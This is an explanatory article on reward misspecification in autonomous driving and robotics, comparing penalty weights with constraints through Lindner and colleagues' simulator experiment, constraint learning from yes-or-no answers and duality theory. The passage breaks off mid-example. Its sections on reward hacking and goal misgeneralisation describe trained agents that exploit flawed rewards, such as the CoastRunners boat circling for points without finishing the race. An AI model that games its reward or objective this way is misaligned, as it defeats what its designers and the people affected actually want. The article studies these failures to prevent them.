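# Reward misspecification in driving and robotics: why human preferences written into the reward fail when the scenario changes

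## Rewards, penalties and constraints: the background

A reward function scores each step of a machine's behaviour with a number. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what that function ranks higher and what the people concerned prefer. In reinforcement learning, a car or robot searches by trial and error for the behaviour with the highest total score, so the score has to reflect everything people want from the machine. People want several things from a drive, such as an early arrival, a smooth ride and a decent distance from everybody else. Engineers usually give each of these a weight and add them up. Weights that produce good driving on one road can produce dangerous or useless driving on another, and one proposed remedy is to take some preferences out of the sum and state them as limits.

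### How a reward function describes a drive

A state is the situation at one moment: the car's position and speed, the road, the traffic around it. An action is what the car does next, such as braking or turning the wheel by some amount. The policy is the rule by which the car chooses its action in each state. After every action the car is in a new state, and the reward function attaches a number, r, to that step. The sum over one drive is the return:

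R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Traffic varies, so the same policy earns different returns on different drives. Training therefore aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over the drives that the policy would produce. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) set out these definitions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, using driving as the example. They add that motion planners and control engineers use the same quantity with the opposite sign, so they minimise a "cost" instead of maximising a reward.

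In driving, the number for each step is typically a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a measured property of the behaviour such as speed or the distance to other cars, and each w is the weight the designer gives it. The weights determine how much of one feature offsets a given amount of another. If a metre of progress adds 0.01 to the reward and a second of waiting subtracts 0.1, then ten metres of progress offset one second of waiting in every situation.

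Knox and colleagues suggest that a complete reward function for driving might have to include progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, residents and the climate. The people affected disagree on how to weight these factors, and the right weights may differ between regions. Most of the value of a drive comes at its end, which slows learning and tempts designers into reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for behaviour they think will help.

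Concern about such weighted sums goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described game-playing programs that assigned numerical weights to pieces gained, mobility and other factors, then chose the move with the highest total. Some adjusted the weights using the record of past games and could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours, but they still played the end game clumsily. Wiener attributed this to their using one strategy throughout, although an almost empty board calls for manoeuvre more than attack. He was more worried about a machine that learned to wage war by playing a war game. If the rules for victory did not match what a country really wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

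### Two ways to write down a preference

Let R now stand for the expected return from the task alone, and C for the expected total of something unwanted over a drive, say the number of times the car passes a cyclist too closely. The designer can subtract a penalty:

maximise R − λC

Here λ is the penalty weight, a number fixed before training. Or the designer can impose a constraint, a requirement that C stay at or below a threshold d, whatever reward is lost:

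maximise R subject to C ≤ d

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the second form as the standard one for safety requirements. It uses a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps one or more cost functions separate from the reward and gives each a threshold chosen by a person. The threshold usually limits the expected total cost, so the constraint is soft and allows some violations. A threshold of 0.01 close passes per drive, for example, allows an average of one close pass per hundred drives. A threshold of zero makes the constraint hard, because the number of close passes cannot be negative and any close pass would raise the average above zero.

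Other versions of the constraint limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, the average total cost over the worst fraction of drives, or the cost in each state separately. Two researchers who both use the term "safety constraint" may therefore be guaranteeing quite different things. In their survey of the field, Wachi, Shen and Sui call the constrained approach prevalent and attribute the lack of a systematic understanding of it to the variety of these formulations.

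### The car behind the cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Its reward function subtracts 0.1 for every second of waiting and 2 for passing too closely. If the road will widen after t seconds, the penalty for waiting until then is 0.1t, which reaches 2 at t = 20. A policy that maximises the return therefore waits if the road will widen in under 20 seconds and passes too closely if it will take longer. For example, the car accepts a penalty of 1.2 for a 12-second wait, but it squeezes past at once if the wait would be 30 seconds, because the penalty for waiting would be 3.

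Training has worked correctly here, because the close pass maximises the reward as written. Raising the penalty for a close pass from 2 to 10 only moves the point at which it becomes optimal from 20 seconds of waiting to 100. A designer who knew that no wait could exceed an hour could set the penalty above 360, and an optimal policy would never pass closely. The penalty would then act as a limit, but Ray and colleagues point out that the system may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. A hard constraint instead forbids the close pass however long the wait. The penalty for waiting still affects other decisions, such as the choice of route, but not whether to pass the cyclist closely.

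Which of the two did the passenger mean? "Don't pass cyclists too closely" could express a trade-off, in which case there is some delay that would justify a close pass, and the designer's job is to find the right number. Or it could express a limit, and then no finite number is right for every wait, even if one happens to give good behaviour on all the roads the designer tried. Nearly every argument for and against constraints comes back to this question. Most passengers probably mean a limit when they talk about cyclists and a trade-off when they talk about smooth braking, since a small jolt is a fair price for an earlier arrival. (The cyclist, whose safety the sum exchanges for the passenger's time, may have a firmer view.)

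OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives a similar example involving money. A car earns a sum for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. The resulting fine for a given constraint in a particular scenario is the Lagrange multiplier, λ*. Ray and colleagues stress that a designer cannot determine this value from the safety requirement before running the training.

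For deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is that people can discuss a threshold expressed in close passes per drive or in metres, whereas a penalty weight has meaning only in relation to the other terms of the sum. Another is that constraints improve accountability. An engineer who lowers the penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 has relaxed the requirement, but the change can look like ordinary tuning, whereas anyone can see that a stated limit has gone up. They concede that where no clear threshold exists, a hard limit draws a sharper line than the problem warrants. For example, it is hard to say at what exact jolt a ride becomes unacceptable.

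A more basic objection, which Ray and colleagues report and try to answer, is that somebody still has to write the cost function, so constraints may only move the mistake elsewhere. The cyclist example supports this objection. If the cyclist stops in a narrow lane to mend a tyre, the constrained car waits until the repair is finished, while a sensible driver would creep past at walking pace. Perhaps the passenger did want a limit, but only on fast close passes, and the designer measured the wrong thing. Ray and colleagues reply with a conjecture that a list of "don'ts" should at least carry over better than a list of "dos", because a rule against striking people holds whatever a robot is building.

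### Changes of goal, surroundings and dynamics

A scenario change is a change in the goal, the surroundings or the dynamics after someone has designed the reward. Any of these changes can cause a car that previously waited to squeeze past instead.

If the goal changes because the passenger needs to reach a hospital, the designer might raise the penalty for waiting from 0.1 to 0.5 per second. Passing a cyclist closely then earns more reward than waiting once the wait exceeds 4 seconds, down from 20, although the designer has not reconsidered how the car should treat cyclists. The surroundings can also change, as when the car leaves a town where room to pass appears within ten seconds and enters a winding lane where it takes a minute. Under the same reward, a policy that never made a close pass in testing should now make them regularly. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear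 Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) uses one change of each sort in a driving simulator. In one, the car has to pull over instead of holding its speed, and in the other, three vehicles block the road.

The dynamics determine which state follows an action in the current state. A heavily loaded van accelerates slowly and needs a longer gap in oncoming traffic to overtake with proper clearance, so waits of 15 seconds become 25, and the penalised policy switches to the close pass. The hard constraint still rules out the close pass in all these cases. But a change in dynamics can also make the constraint wrong. A clearance that is safe on a dry road may be too small on ice, and if the designer defined "too closely" as a fixed number of metres, both the constraint and the penalty are wrong.

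### When the reward is not to blame

A car can pass a cyclist too closely even when its reward function is correctly specified. One check is to compare the return of the close pass with the return of what people wanted the car to do, which was to wait. If the close pass has the higher return, the reward is misspecified, but if waiting does, something else caused the car to pass.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses traffic to illustrate three kinds of misspecified reward. In misweighting, the reward measures the right things but weights them badly, for example by penalizing acceleration, and therefore carbon emissions, too lightly. In ontological misspecification, the designer substitutes a different quantity for the one that matters, such as average speed for average commuting time. In the third kind, the measurement covers too small an area.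 For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways can push congestion into local streets. If the passenger meant a limit, the cyclist reward looks like misweighting, except that no single finite weight fixes it for every length of wait.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the specified reward while lowering what the designer wanted. Misspecification exists in the written reward before any training starts, and hacking is how a policy may then exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues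 think the circling would probably not have arisen if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment, which is also the problem when the scenario changes.

Researchers define reward hacking differently. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. The threshold for poor performance has to be chosen, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the performance of a base policy, which for cars can be typical human driving. Only a policy that does worse than the base policy by the true reward counts as hacking. A car that occasionally passes a cyclist too closely, but otherwise drives better than people do, therefore has a misspecified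 reward without hacking it.

To an observer, a car that poorly optimises a sound reward can look the same as one with a misspecified reward. When the wait is 8 seconds, a badly trained car squeezes past and takes a penalty of 2, although waiting would have lost it only 0.8. More or better training fixes this. When the wait is 30 seconds, the reward itself favours the close pass, so better training only makes the car do it more reliably.

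In goal misgeneralisation, a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy trained on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

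Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be able to do the intended task in the new setting. They studied a system that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system followed it just as competently and accumulated negative reward. When they turned the system's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure of capability.

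In driving, if every cyclist in training wore a yellow jacket, a policy might learn to keep clear of yellow jackets and pass all other cyclists closely, even if the reward correctly deducted 2 for each close pass. Rewriting the penalty as a constraint would not help much, because a system that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise it badly.

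## A driving-simulator experiment: the same preferences as a penalty and as a constraint

To make the case for constraints, Lindner and colleagues wrote one set of driving rules both as a penalty and as a constraint, then changed the goal and the road to see which version still produced acceptable driving. Their conference talk begins with an instruction a passenger might give, "Drive to the grocery store." Reaching the store is the reward, and following the driving rules is the constraint. The goal is easy to measure, but it may take a person to judge whether a drive feels safe and comfortable, so they also designed a procedure for learning the constraint from yes-or-no answers.

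### The simulator and its rules

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced the simulator in 2017 to study how a car could learn a reward function from people's preferences. Lindner and colleagues adapted it to include several tasks. It simulates a three-lane highway. The car is a point with a position, a heading and a speed, and at each step its controller sets the steering and acceleration. Another car follows a fixed path. A drive lasts 20 steps and involves no chance, so a controller is a list of 20 actions chosen in advance.

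In the base scenario, the reward for each step is −(v − 0.4)², where v is the car's speed in the simulator's own units, so the reward is zero at the target speed of 0.4 and negative at any other speed. A stationary car receives a reward of −0.16 per step.

Six other features describe the driving rules. The cost of a drive, C, is their weighted sum over all 20 steps, and the constraint is C ≤ 1. The last column of the table shows for how many steps a car could completely break each rule and stay within the limit, if it broke no others.

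| Rule | Feature at each step | Weight | Steps within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the street | 1 off the street, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Stay in a lane | Near 0 at the centre of a lane, near 1 elsewhere | 0.05 | 20 |
| Stay aligned with the street | 0 when parallel to it, 1 at right angles | 0.02 | 20 |
| Don't drive backwards | 1 at negative speed, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 1 above a speed of 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
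| Don't get too close to other cars | Near 0 at a distance, 1.35 if the positions coincide | 0.8 | 0 |

The penalised controller maximises R − λC, and the constrained controller maximises R subject to C ≤ 1. Both use the same six features with the same relative weights, so they differ only in whether the preferences are written as a penalty or as a constraint.

The two controllers also use nearly the same search method, the cross-entropy method, which draws many random lists of actions, keeps the best few, draws new lists that resemble those, and repeats. The penalised controller keeps the lists with the highest R − λC. The constrained controller needs no λ, because it keeps the lists with the lowest C until enough lists meet the limit, and then keeps the lists with the highest R among those that do.

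### A new goal and a blocked road

Lindner and colleagues take a penalty from the base scenario and reuse it in two others. In one, the car should pull over to the right instead of holding its speed, so the reward becomes −(x − x_r)², where x is the car's sideways position and x_r is the centre of the right-hand lane. The car with the penalty fails to pull over because the penalty is too strong, while the car with the constraint pulls over safely.

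In the other scenario, the goal is still to hold the target speed, but three vehicles block the road. The penalised car tries to drive through them because the reward for keeping its speed outweighs the penalty for getting too close. The constrained car stops before reaching them.

The two failures need opposite changes to λ. A larger λ would make the car more likely to stop at the blockage but even less likely to pull over. An example using the published weights and invented distances shows how this can happen. In this example, a car that stays in its lane instead of pulling over loses 0.02 per step, or 0.3 over the last 15 steps. Changing lanes adds about 0.3 to C, mostly because the car spends five steps between lane centres. The car gains by pulling over only if λ is below about 1.

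Suppose the car at the blockage would have to stand still for the last ten steps, which loses 1.6. If it could instead get through by overlapping another vehicle for a single step, that step would add 1.08 to C. Driving through then gives the higher total unless λ is above about 1.5. No single λ produces the right behaviour in both cases. The two task rewards are in different units, squared distance and squared speed, so there was little reason to expect one λ to suit both.

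### Trying every penalty weight

To check whether they had simply picked a bad λ, the researchers varied it. For each value, they searched for the controller with the highest R − λC in each scenario, then recorded its reward and cost separately. *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023), a doctoral thesis that retells the experiment, plots the results for λ from 0 to 2, with costs on a scale that reaches 6, or six times the limit.

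Each scenario needed a different λ to get the best reward with a cost below 1. A designer would have had to retune the penalty for each new scenario, while the threshold stayed at 1.

Tuning λ did not fully close the gap either. In every scenario, the penalized controller with the smallest λ that met the limit still earned less reward than the constrained controller. One likely reason is that a weighted sum can miss the best solution within the limit, whatever the weight, because the cost of the optimal drive may jump from above 1 to well below it as λ rises. The search method may also account for some of the difference, since it relies on random sampling and is not guaranteed to find the best drive. Lindner reports that in another driving simulator it occasionally failed to find any drive that met the constraints. The need to retune is therefore a firmer finding than the remaining gap, and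 it matters more to a designer.

### What the comparison assumes

Lindner and colleagues judge each drive by whether C is at most 1. The constrained search enforces that same limit, so the constrained controller was bound to do well on this measure, and the experiment cannot show that people want a limit in the first place. Suppose passengers would accept rule-breaking in exchange for progress at a fixed rate, and R − 1.2C described their preferences perfectly. The penalised controller with λ = 1.2 would then be the best possible in all three scenarios, even if it drove through the blockage, and the constrained controller would have the wrong objective.

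The experiment shows what goes wrong when the passenger meant a limit, as with the cyclist, but the designer wrote it as a trade-off. Ordinary changes to the scenario can make the car too timid or too reckless.

The method also helps both controllers considerably. The researchers ran a new search in every scenario, so each list of 20 actions already took account of where the blocking vehicles stood. This is partly why the constrained car stops in time. Only the written preference carried over from one scenario to the next, not a trained driver. A real car has to use a policy trained earlier, on roads that may not have included a blockage.

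A new search under a constraint also does some of the retuning that a designer would otherwise do. A designer could instead automate the retuning of λ by raising it in each scenario until the cost falls to 1, as in the procedure that OpenAI described for collision fines. This would probably shrink the gap between the two approaches a lot. But that procedure needs the threshold as its target, so it is a way of enforcing the constraint. The experiment shows that a threshold carried over between these scenarios and a fixed λ did not. It leaves open how a car should enforce the threshold while driving.

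Perhaps the most serious weakness of the constraint is that C is itself a weighted sum, so the car can still trade one kind of rule-breaking for another. Three steps above the speed limit add 0.9 to C and are therefore allowed, as are two steps in reverse. The weight for leaving the street would by itself also allow three steps, for a total of 0.9, but a car off the street is also out of its lane, which raises the total to 1.05 and limits the car to two steps. The car can therefore leave the street briefly if the reward is high enough, even though "stay on the street" sounds like a hard rule.

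These exchange rates can go wrong when the scenario changes, just as λ did. If roadworks force the car out of its lane for ten steps, that alone adds 0.5 to the constraint's total. The car can then speed for only one step, instead of the three allowed on an empty road, although the roadworks have no bearing on how much speeding is acceptable. A separate limit for each rule would remove the problem. Lindner and colleagues name the single additive constraint as a limitation of their theoretical analysis and expect the method to extend to several constraints that must all hold.

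The range of tests is also narrow. The experiment uses one simulator and one change of each sort, and both changes were chosen to illustrate the argument. The dynamics stay the same throughout, so the results don't show what would happen on ice or in a heavily loaded van. Three scenarios are enough to refute the idea that a penalty weight that works in one scenario can safely stay fixed in others, but they are far too few to estimate how often a fixed weight fails, or by how much.

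### Learning the constraint from yes-or-no answers

So far the designer has known the six weights. Lindner and colleagues mainly consider the case where nobody has written them down and the only way to find out whether a drive is acceptable is to ask people. They compare this to developing a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers should like. The manufacturer can calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookies and run a tasting to learn whether people like them.

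In the driving version, the designer starts with a fixed set of ready-made controllers and knows the reward and features of each. A query consists of showing one whole drive and asking whether it is acceptable. The designer wants to find the acceptable controller with the highest reward in as few queries as possible. Researchers call this constrained best-arm identification. The term "arm" comes from casino slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and here each controller is an arm.

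A simulated person gave partly random answers. The researchers rescaled the costs to lie between −1 and 1, with the limit at 0. The simulated person calls a controller with rescaled cost c "unacceptable" with probability (1 + c)/2. A controller far over the limit almost always gets that answer, but one slightly over it, at c = 0.1, gets it only 55% of the time. Telling 55% from 50% with any confidence takes several hundred answers. Halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number needed, and the lower bound that Lindner and colleagues prove for any learning procedure has the same inverse-square form.

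Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning or ACOL, saves queries by ignoring controllers that can no longer matter. It works as follows:

1. Every controller starts in the undecided set.
2. ACOL chooses a batch of queries that will most reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about any undecided controller.
3. From the answers, it estimates the weights of the features and calculates a confidence interval for each controller's cost, meaning a range that very probably contains the true value.
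4. If the whole interval is within the limit, the controller is acceptable. If the whole interval is above the limit, it is unacceptable. Either way it leaves the undecided set.
5. ACOL also removes every undecided controller whose reward is lower than that of the best acceptable one found so far, since it could not win even if it were acceptable.
6. The procedure repeats from step 2 until the undecided set is empty, then returns the acceptable controller with the highest reward.

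Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, an answer about one drive also gives information about others. For example, if a fast drive and a slow drive both leave the street, an answer about either helps estimate the weight for leaving it. Step 5 makes it unnecessary to determine whether a slow, low-reward controller is acceptable, because the designer would never choose it.

Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL returns the correct controller with at least a chosen probability, which they set at 95%. In the driving simulator, it needed about 100,000 queries, fewer than any other method they tested with the same kind of guarantee. Answering them would take one person about 280 hours at ten seconds each.

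ACOL needs so many queries partly because of its guarantee. Calculating the intervals requires that earlier answers not influence which questions come next, so ACOL discards its old answers after each batch. A greedy version keeps all the answers and chooses one query at a time, but its theoretical intervals are even wider. When the width was instead tuned as a setting, narrower intervals let the greedy version finish in only about 1,000 queries, or under three hours at the same pace. It still found the correct controller every time, as long as the intervals were not too narrow.

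In a simulation, the researchers can check the result against the true constraint and see which settings make the result too narrow. A car manufacturer with real passengers can't make this check, so it would have to use a setting chosen in simulation without knowing whether it still worked.

The simulated person's errors are also independent, and their frequency depends on the distance to the limit exactly as the algorithm assumes. A real passenger who dislikes being near lorries will dislike it every time they see the same drive, so 400 repetitions will not average out the effect on their answers. Neither query count is therefore a good forecast of how many questions real people would have to answer.

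ACOL may show drives that break the rules while it is learning, which is harmless in a simulation. Only the final choice has to satisfy the constraint. A more cautious method, which asks only about controllers already known to be acceptable, needed many more queries on a simple test problem and got stuck on all the other problems.

Even taken together, the two halves of the paper do not quite show that a car could learn a constraint in one scenario and use it in the next. The comparison of penalties and constraints used the true weights, and the researchers ran ACOL separately in each of the three scenarios. ACOL also stops as soon as it has identified the best controller in the set it was given. If none of the promising controllers drives backwards, ACOL is unlikely to learn how much people object to reversing, and this gap would matter if a new task made reversing attractive.

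### Later work

The three-scenario comparison appears to have no published replication or rebuttal. Lindner reports a related result from a simulated road intersection. When the goal changed, preferences learned as penalties led to substantially more violations than constraints learned from demonstrations. Lindner thinks this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The thesis describes the lack of extended studies with people as the central gap between this research and real applications.

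Other researchers have continued to study the learning problem, mostly with medicine in mind. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider the search for the most potent drug whose toxicity and solubility stay within safe thresholds. They let the experimenter test safety and potency separately, as laboratories can. Hu, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Learning the Best Under Constraints*, let the results depend on the circumstances as well as the option chosen, as when a treatment's benefits and side effects differ between patients. A driving rule that depended on the weather would have a similar structure.

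*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) is the closest successor on the driving side. It reuses the lane change and the blocked road and adds a third task, overtaking on a two-lane highway. Its method trains a neural network to classify each combination of state and action as safe or unsafe, rather than assuming that the cost is a weighted sum. Training then adjusts the penalty weight automatically to keep the total cost within its threshold. The resulting policy responds to the state of the road, whereas Lindner and colleagues used a fixed list of actions.

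In all three driving tasks, this policy broke the rules about as rarely as one trained with the true cost function, and far less often than one trained on the reward alone. But Chirra and colleagues did not include a policy with a fixed penalty, so their results support learning constraints but do not show whether constraints carry over better than penalties. In the driving tasks, their method also needed a label saying whether each step was safe. Early in training the car drove so badly that any longer stretch would have been labeled unsafe, and the network could not have learned which steps made it so.

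They did test a change of body, which changes the dynamics. They took a cost function learned while training a simple simulated robot and used it, without further feedback, to train Doggo, a robot with a different body. On one task, Doggo earned about a quarter less reward than with the true cost function, but it broke the rules less often, on 0.18% of steps instead of 0.63%. On the other task, it earned about a sixth less, and its average cost was 37, below the limit of 40.

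To make this work, Chirra and colleagues had to prevent the learned cost from depending on the robot's own speed or acceleration, since those readings differ between bodies. This restriction is reasonable for a rule about staying away from obstacles, but it would not work for a speed limit or for a safe following distance that grows with speed. A computer script again supplied the feedback, using the true cost function. The researchers expect people's feedback to be noisier and call for experiments with human evaluators.

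## Mathematical results: why a fixed penalty weight does not carry over

In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulator, each scenario needed its own penalty weight, while the threshold could stay at 1. According to optimisation theory, this is because the weight needed to enforce a limit depends on how much reward a car can gain by breaking the rule on a given road. In some problems, no weight enforces the limit. The theory also provides the best argument for fixed weights, which is that a single reward function can represent some preferences exactly on every road.

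### The penalty weight as a price

The Lagrangian combines the expected return R, the expected cost C and the threshold d into one function of the policy π and the weight λ:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian L is the same as maximising the penalised objective R − λC.

Let V(d) be the best return that any policy can earn within the limit, and let U(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A policy within the limit has C − d at or below zero, so its L is at least as large as its R. U(λ) is therefore an upper bound on V(d) for every penalty weight λ, and λ* is the weight that gives the lowest bound.

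Suppose the lowest bound is exact, so that U(λ*) = V(d), and somebody changes the threshold to d′. The best policy under the new limit earns V(d′) at a cost of at most d′, and its L at λ* cannot exceed V(d). Rearranging gives

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

The car gains at most λ* in reward if the designer relaxes the limit by one unit, and loses at least λ* if the designer tightens it by one unit. λ* is therefore measured in units of reward per unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a "learned price of constraint violation". Because λ* is the slope of V at d, and V depends on the rewards and the dynamics, a change in the rewards or the dynamics can change λ* even if the limit stays the same.

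### Fast and slow driving

Suppose a car has two policies. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 per drive, with two close passes. Driving slowly earns 4, with none. The limit is an average of one close pass per drive.

The car can also mix the two policies, for example by tossing a coin before each drive. If it drives fast on a share p of its drives, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is 2p. The largest share the limit allows is p = 1/2, which gives an average reward of 7. The Lagrangians of the two pure policies are 10 − λ for fast driving and 4 + λ for slow driving, and λ* is the value of λ that minimizes the larger of the two. This happens where they are equal, at λ* = 3, and the bound there is 7, the same as the average reward of the even mixture. More generally, when the limit lies between the two policies' costs, λ* is the extra reward from fast driving divided by its extra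 cost.

The table shows what happens if the designer keeps λ at 3 while the scenario changes. The limit stays at 1 throughout.

| Scenario | Fast driving earns | Fast driving costs | λ* | Best return within the limit | Choice with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Fast and slow tie |
| Speed is worth more | 16 | 2 | 6 | 10 | Always fast, at cost 2 |
| Speed is worth less | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Always slow, earning 4 |
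| More cyclists | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Always slow, earning 4 |
| Fewer cyclists | 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 | Always fast, at cost 1.5 |

When speed is worth more, the penalised car averages twice the limit. When speed is worth less, the car earns 1.5 less reward than the limit allows.

In the last row, a cautious designer set λ to 3.1 in the original scenario, so the car always drove slowly and never passed anybody closely. On a road with fewer cyclists, the penalty for a fast drive falls from 6.2 to 4.65, and the car now drives fast every time. The average number of close passes rises from 0 to 1.5, even though the road is safer.

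A much larger weight would avoid this. With λ = 10, the car stays within the limit in all five scenarios, but it also drives slowly in all five and earns 4 where it could have earned up to 10. Even this weight would fail in a scenario where the reward for speed was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about dynamics in general. The weights that bring the penalised problem close to the constrained one depend on the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which a learning system usually doesn't know at the start. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how large the differences can be. It tests eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The largest weight that kept the return above 75%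 of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. In a pair of navigation tasks that differ mainly in the robot's body, the simpler robot kept more than 75% of its return at a weight of 30, while the car-like robot lost at least a quarter. These figures are upper limits on usable weights, not values of λ*, but a designer who copied a weight from one environment to another could be wrong by a factor of 30.

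### When the right weight exists

The derivation assumed that the duality gap, the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best return within the limit, is zero. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this holds if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The proof also lets policies choose actions at random, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step.

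Their result is not obvious, because the return is a complicated function of the policy, and such problems often have a gap. The proof represents each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so it has their average reward and average cost. The best return, plotted against the threshold, therefore never falls below the straight line between two achievable points. In the fast and slow example, it follows that line, from 4 at a threshold of 0 to 10 at a threshold of 2.

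Real systems use neural networks, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the approximation is good. An error of ε in the action probabilities changes the shares of time by at most ε/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the error can grow up to a hundredfold. Planning further ahead, with γ closer to 1, therefore requires a better approximation.

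In a single scenario, penalty weights and thresholds describe the same set of best trade-offs, so a designer can use a penalty but still has to find the weight that matches the threshold. A hard constraint sets the threshold at zero, which is already the lowest possible cost, so no policy can go below it. The theorem then no longer guarantees a suitable finite weight, and for the car behind the cyclist no finite weight was right for every length of wait.

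The theorem also assumes one fixed set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a policy that must meet its limit in the worst case over a range of possible dynamics, as a car must when the road could be dry or icy. In a small worked example, the duality gap is zero only when the range shrinks to a single known value.

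### Why the right weight can still give the wrong policy

Even a designer who knows λ* exactly may not get the constrained policy. In the original scenario with λ = 3, fast driving scores 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 and slow driving also scores 4, so every mixture of the two scores 4 as well. Maximising the penalised score can therefore produce a policy that always drives fast instead of the even mixture.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that λ* solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". A problem with a single reward always has a best policy that uses no randomness, but in a constrained problem every best policy may be random. In that case, some wrong, non-random policy scores as well under λ* as the random policy the designer wants. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays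 all three moves equally often. Knowing the opponent's strategy therefore does not tell a player that the only safe reply is to do the same.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example of a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. One good policy is to choose at random, with equal probability, between staying and moving on. The designer could instead replace the two requirements with weighted rewards. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little time to meet both requirements. If either weight is above 1, it settles permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. No choice of weights therefore singles out the policy the designer wanted, although the duality gap is zero. Procedures that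 keep adjusting the weights can avoid this problem, but the robot then switches between policies and satisfies the requirements only over time.

Random policies also weaken the case for constraints. Szepesvári notes that randomisation raises questions of accountability in engineering, and gives autonomous driving as an example. If a car passes a cyclist closely because of a random choice, keeping the fleet's average within the limit does little to excuse it. If the designer rules out randomness, the best policy in the example that meets the limit is to drive slowly every time, which earns 4 instead of 7. In larger problems, even determining whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

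His own two-state example shows another weakness. A machine starts either on the left or on the right. Moving from left to right adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a second total, which must not be negative on average. Starting on the right adds 1 to both. If half of all runs start on the left, the machine can always move. If three quarters do, it can move in only a third of the runs that start there. The constrained policy depends on how often each starting point occurs, whereas an ordinary reward always has one policy that is best from every start. When the traffic changes, a threshold still describes what people want, but the policy that satisfies it may need recalculating.

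### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues use an example in which the trouble goes beyond ties. The task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

where ε lies between 0 and 1. To picture it, let x be a driving style, with cos x as the delay and sin x as the risk. A bolder style means less delay and more risk. The best choice within the limit is the boldest one allowed, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 that is about 0.52, with a delay of 0.87.

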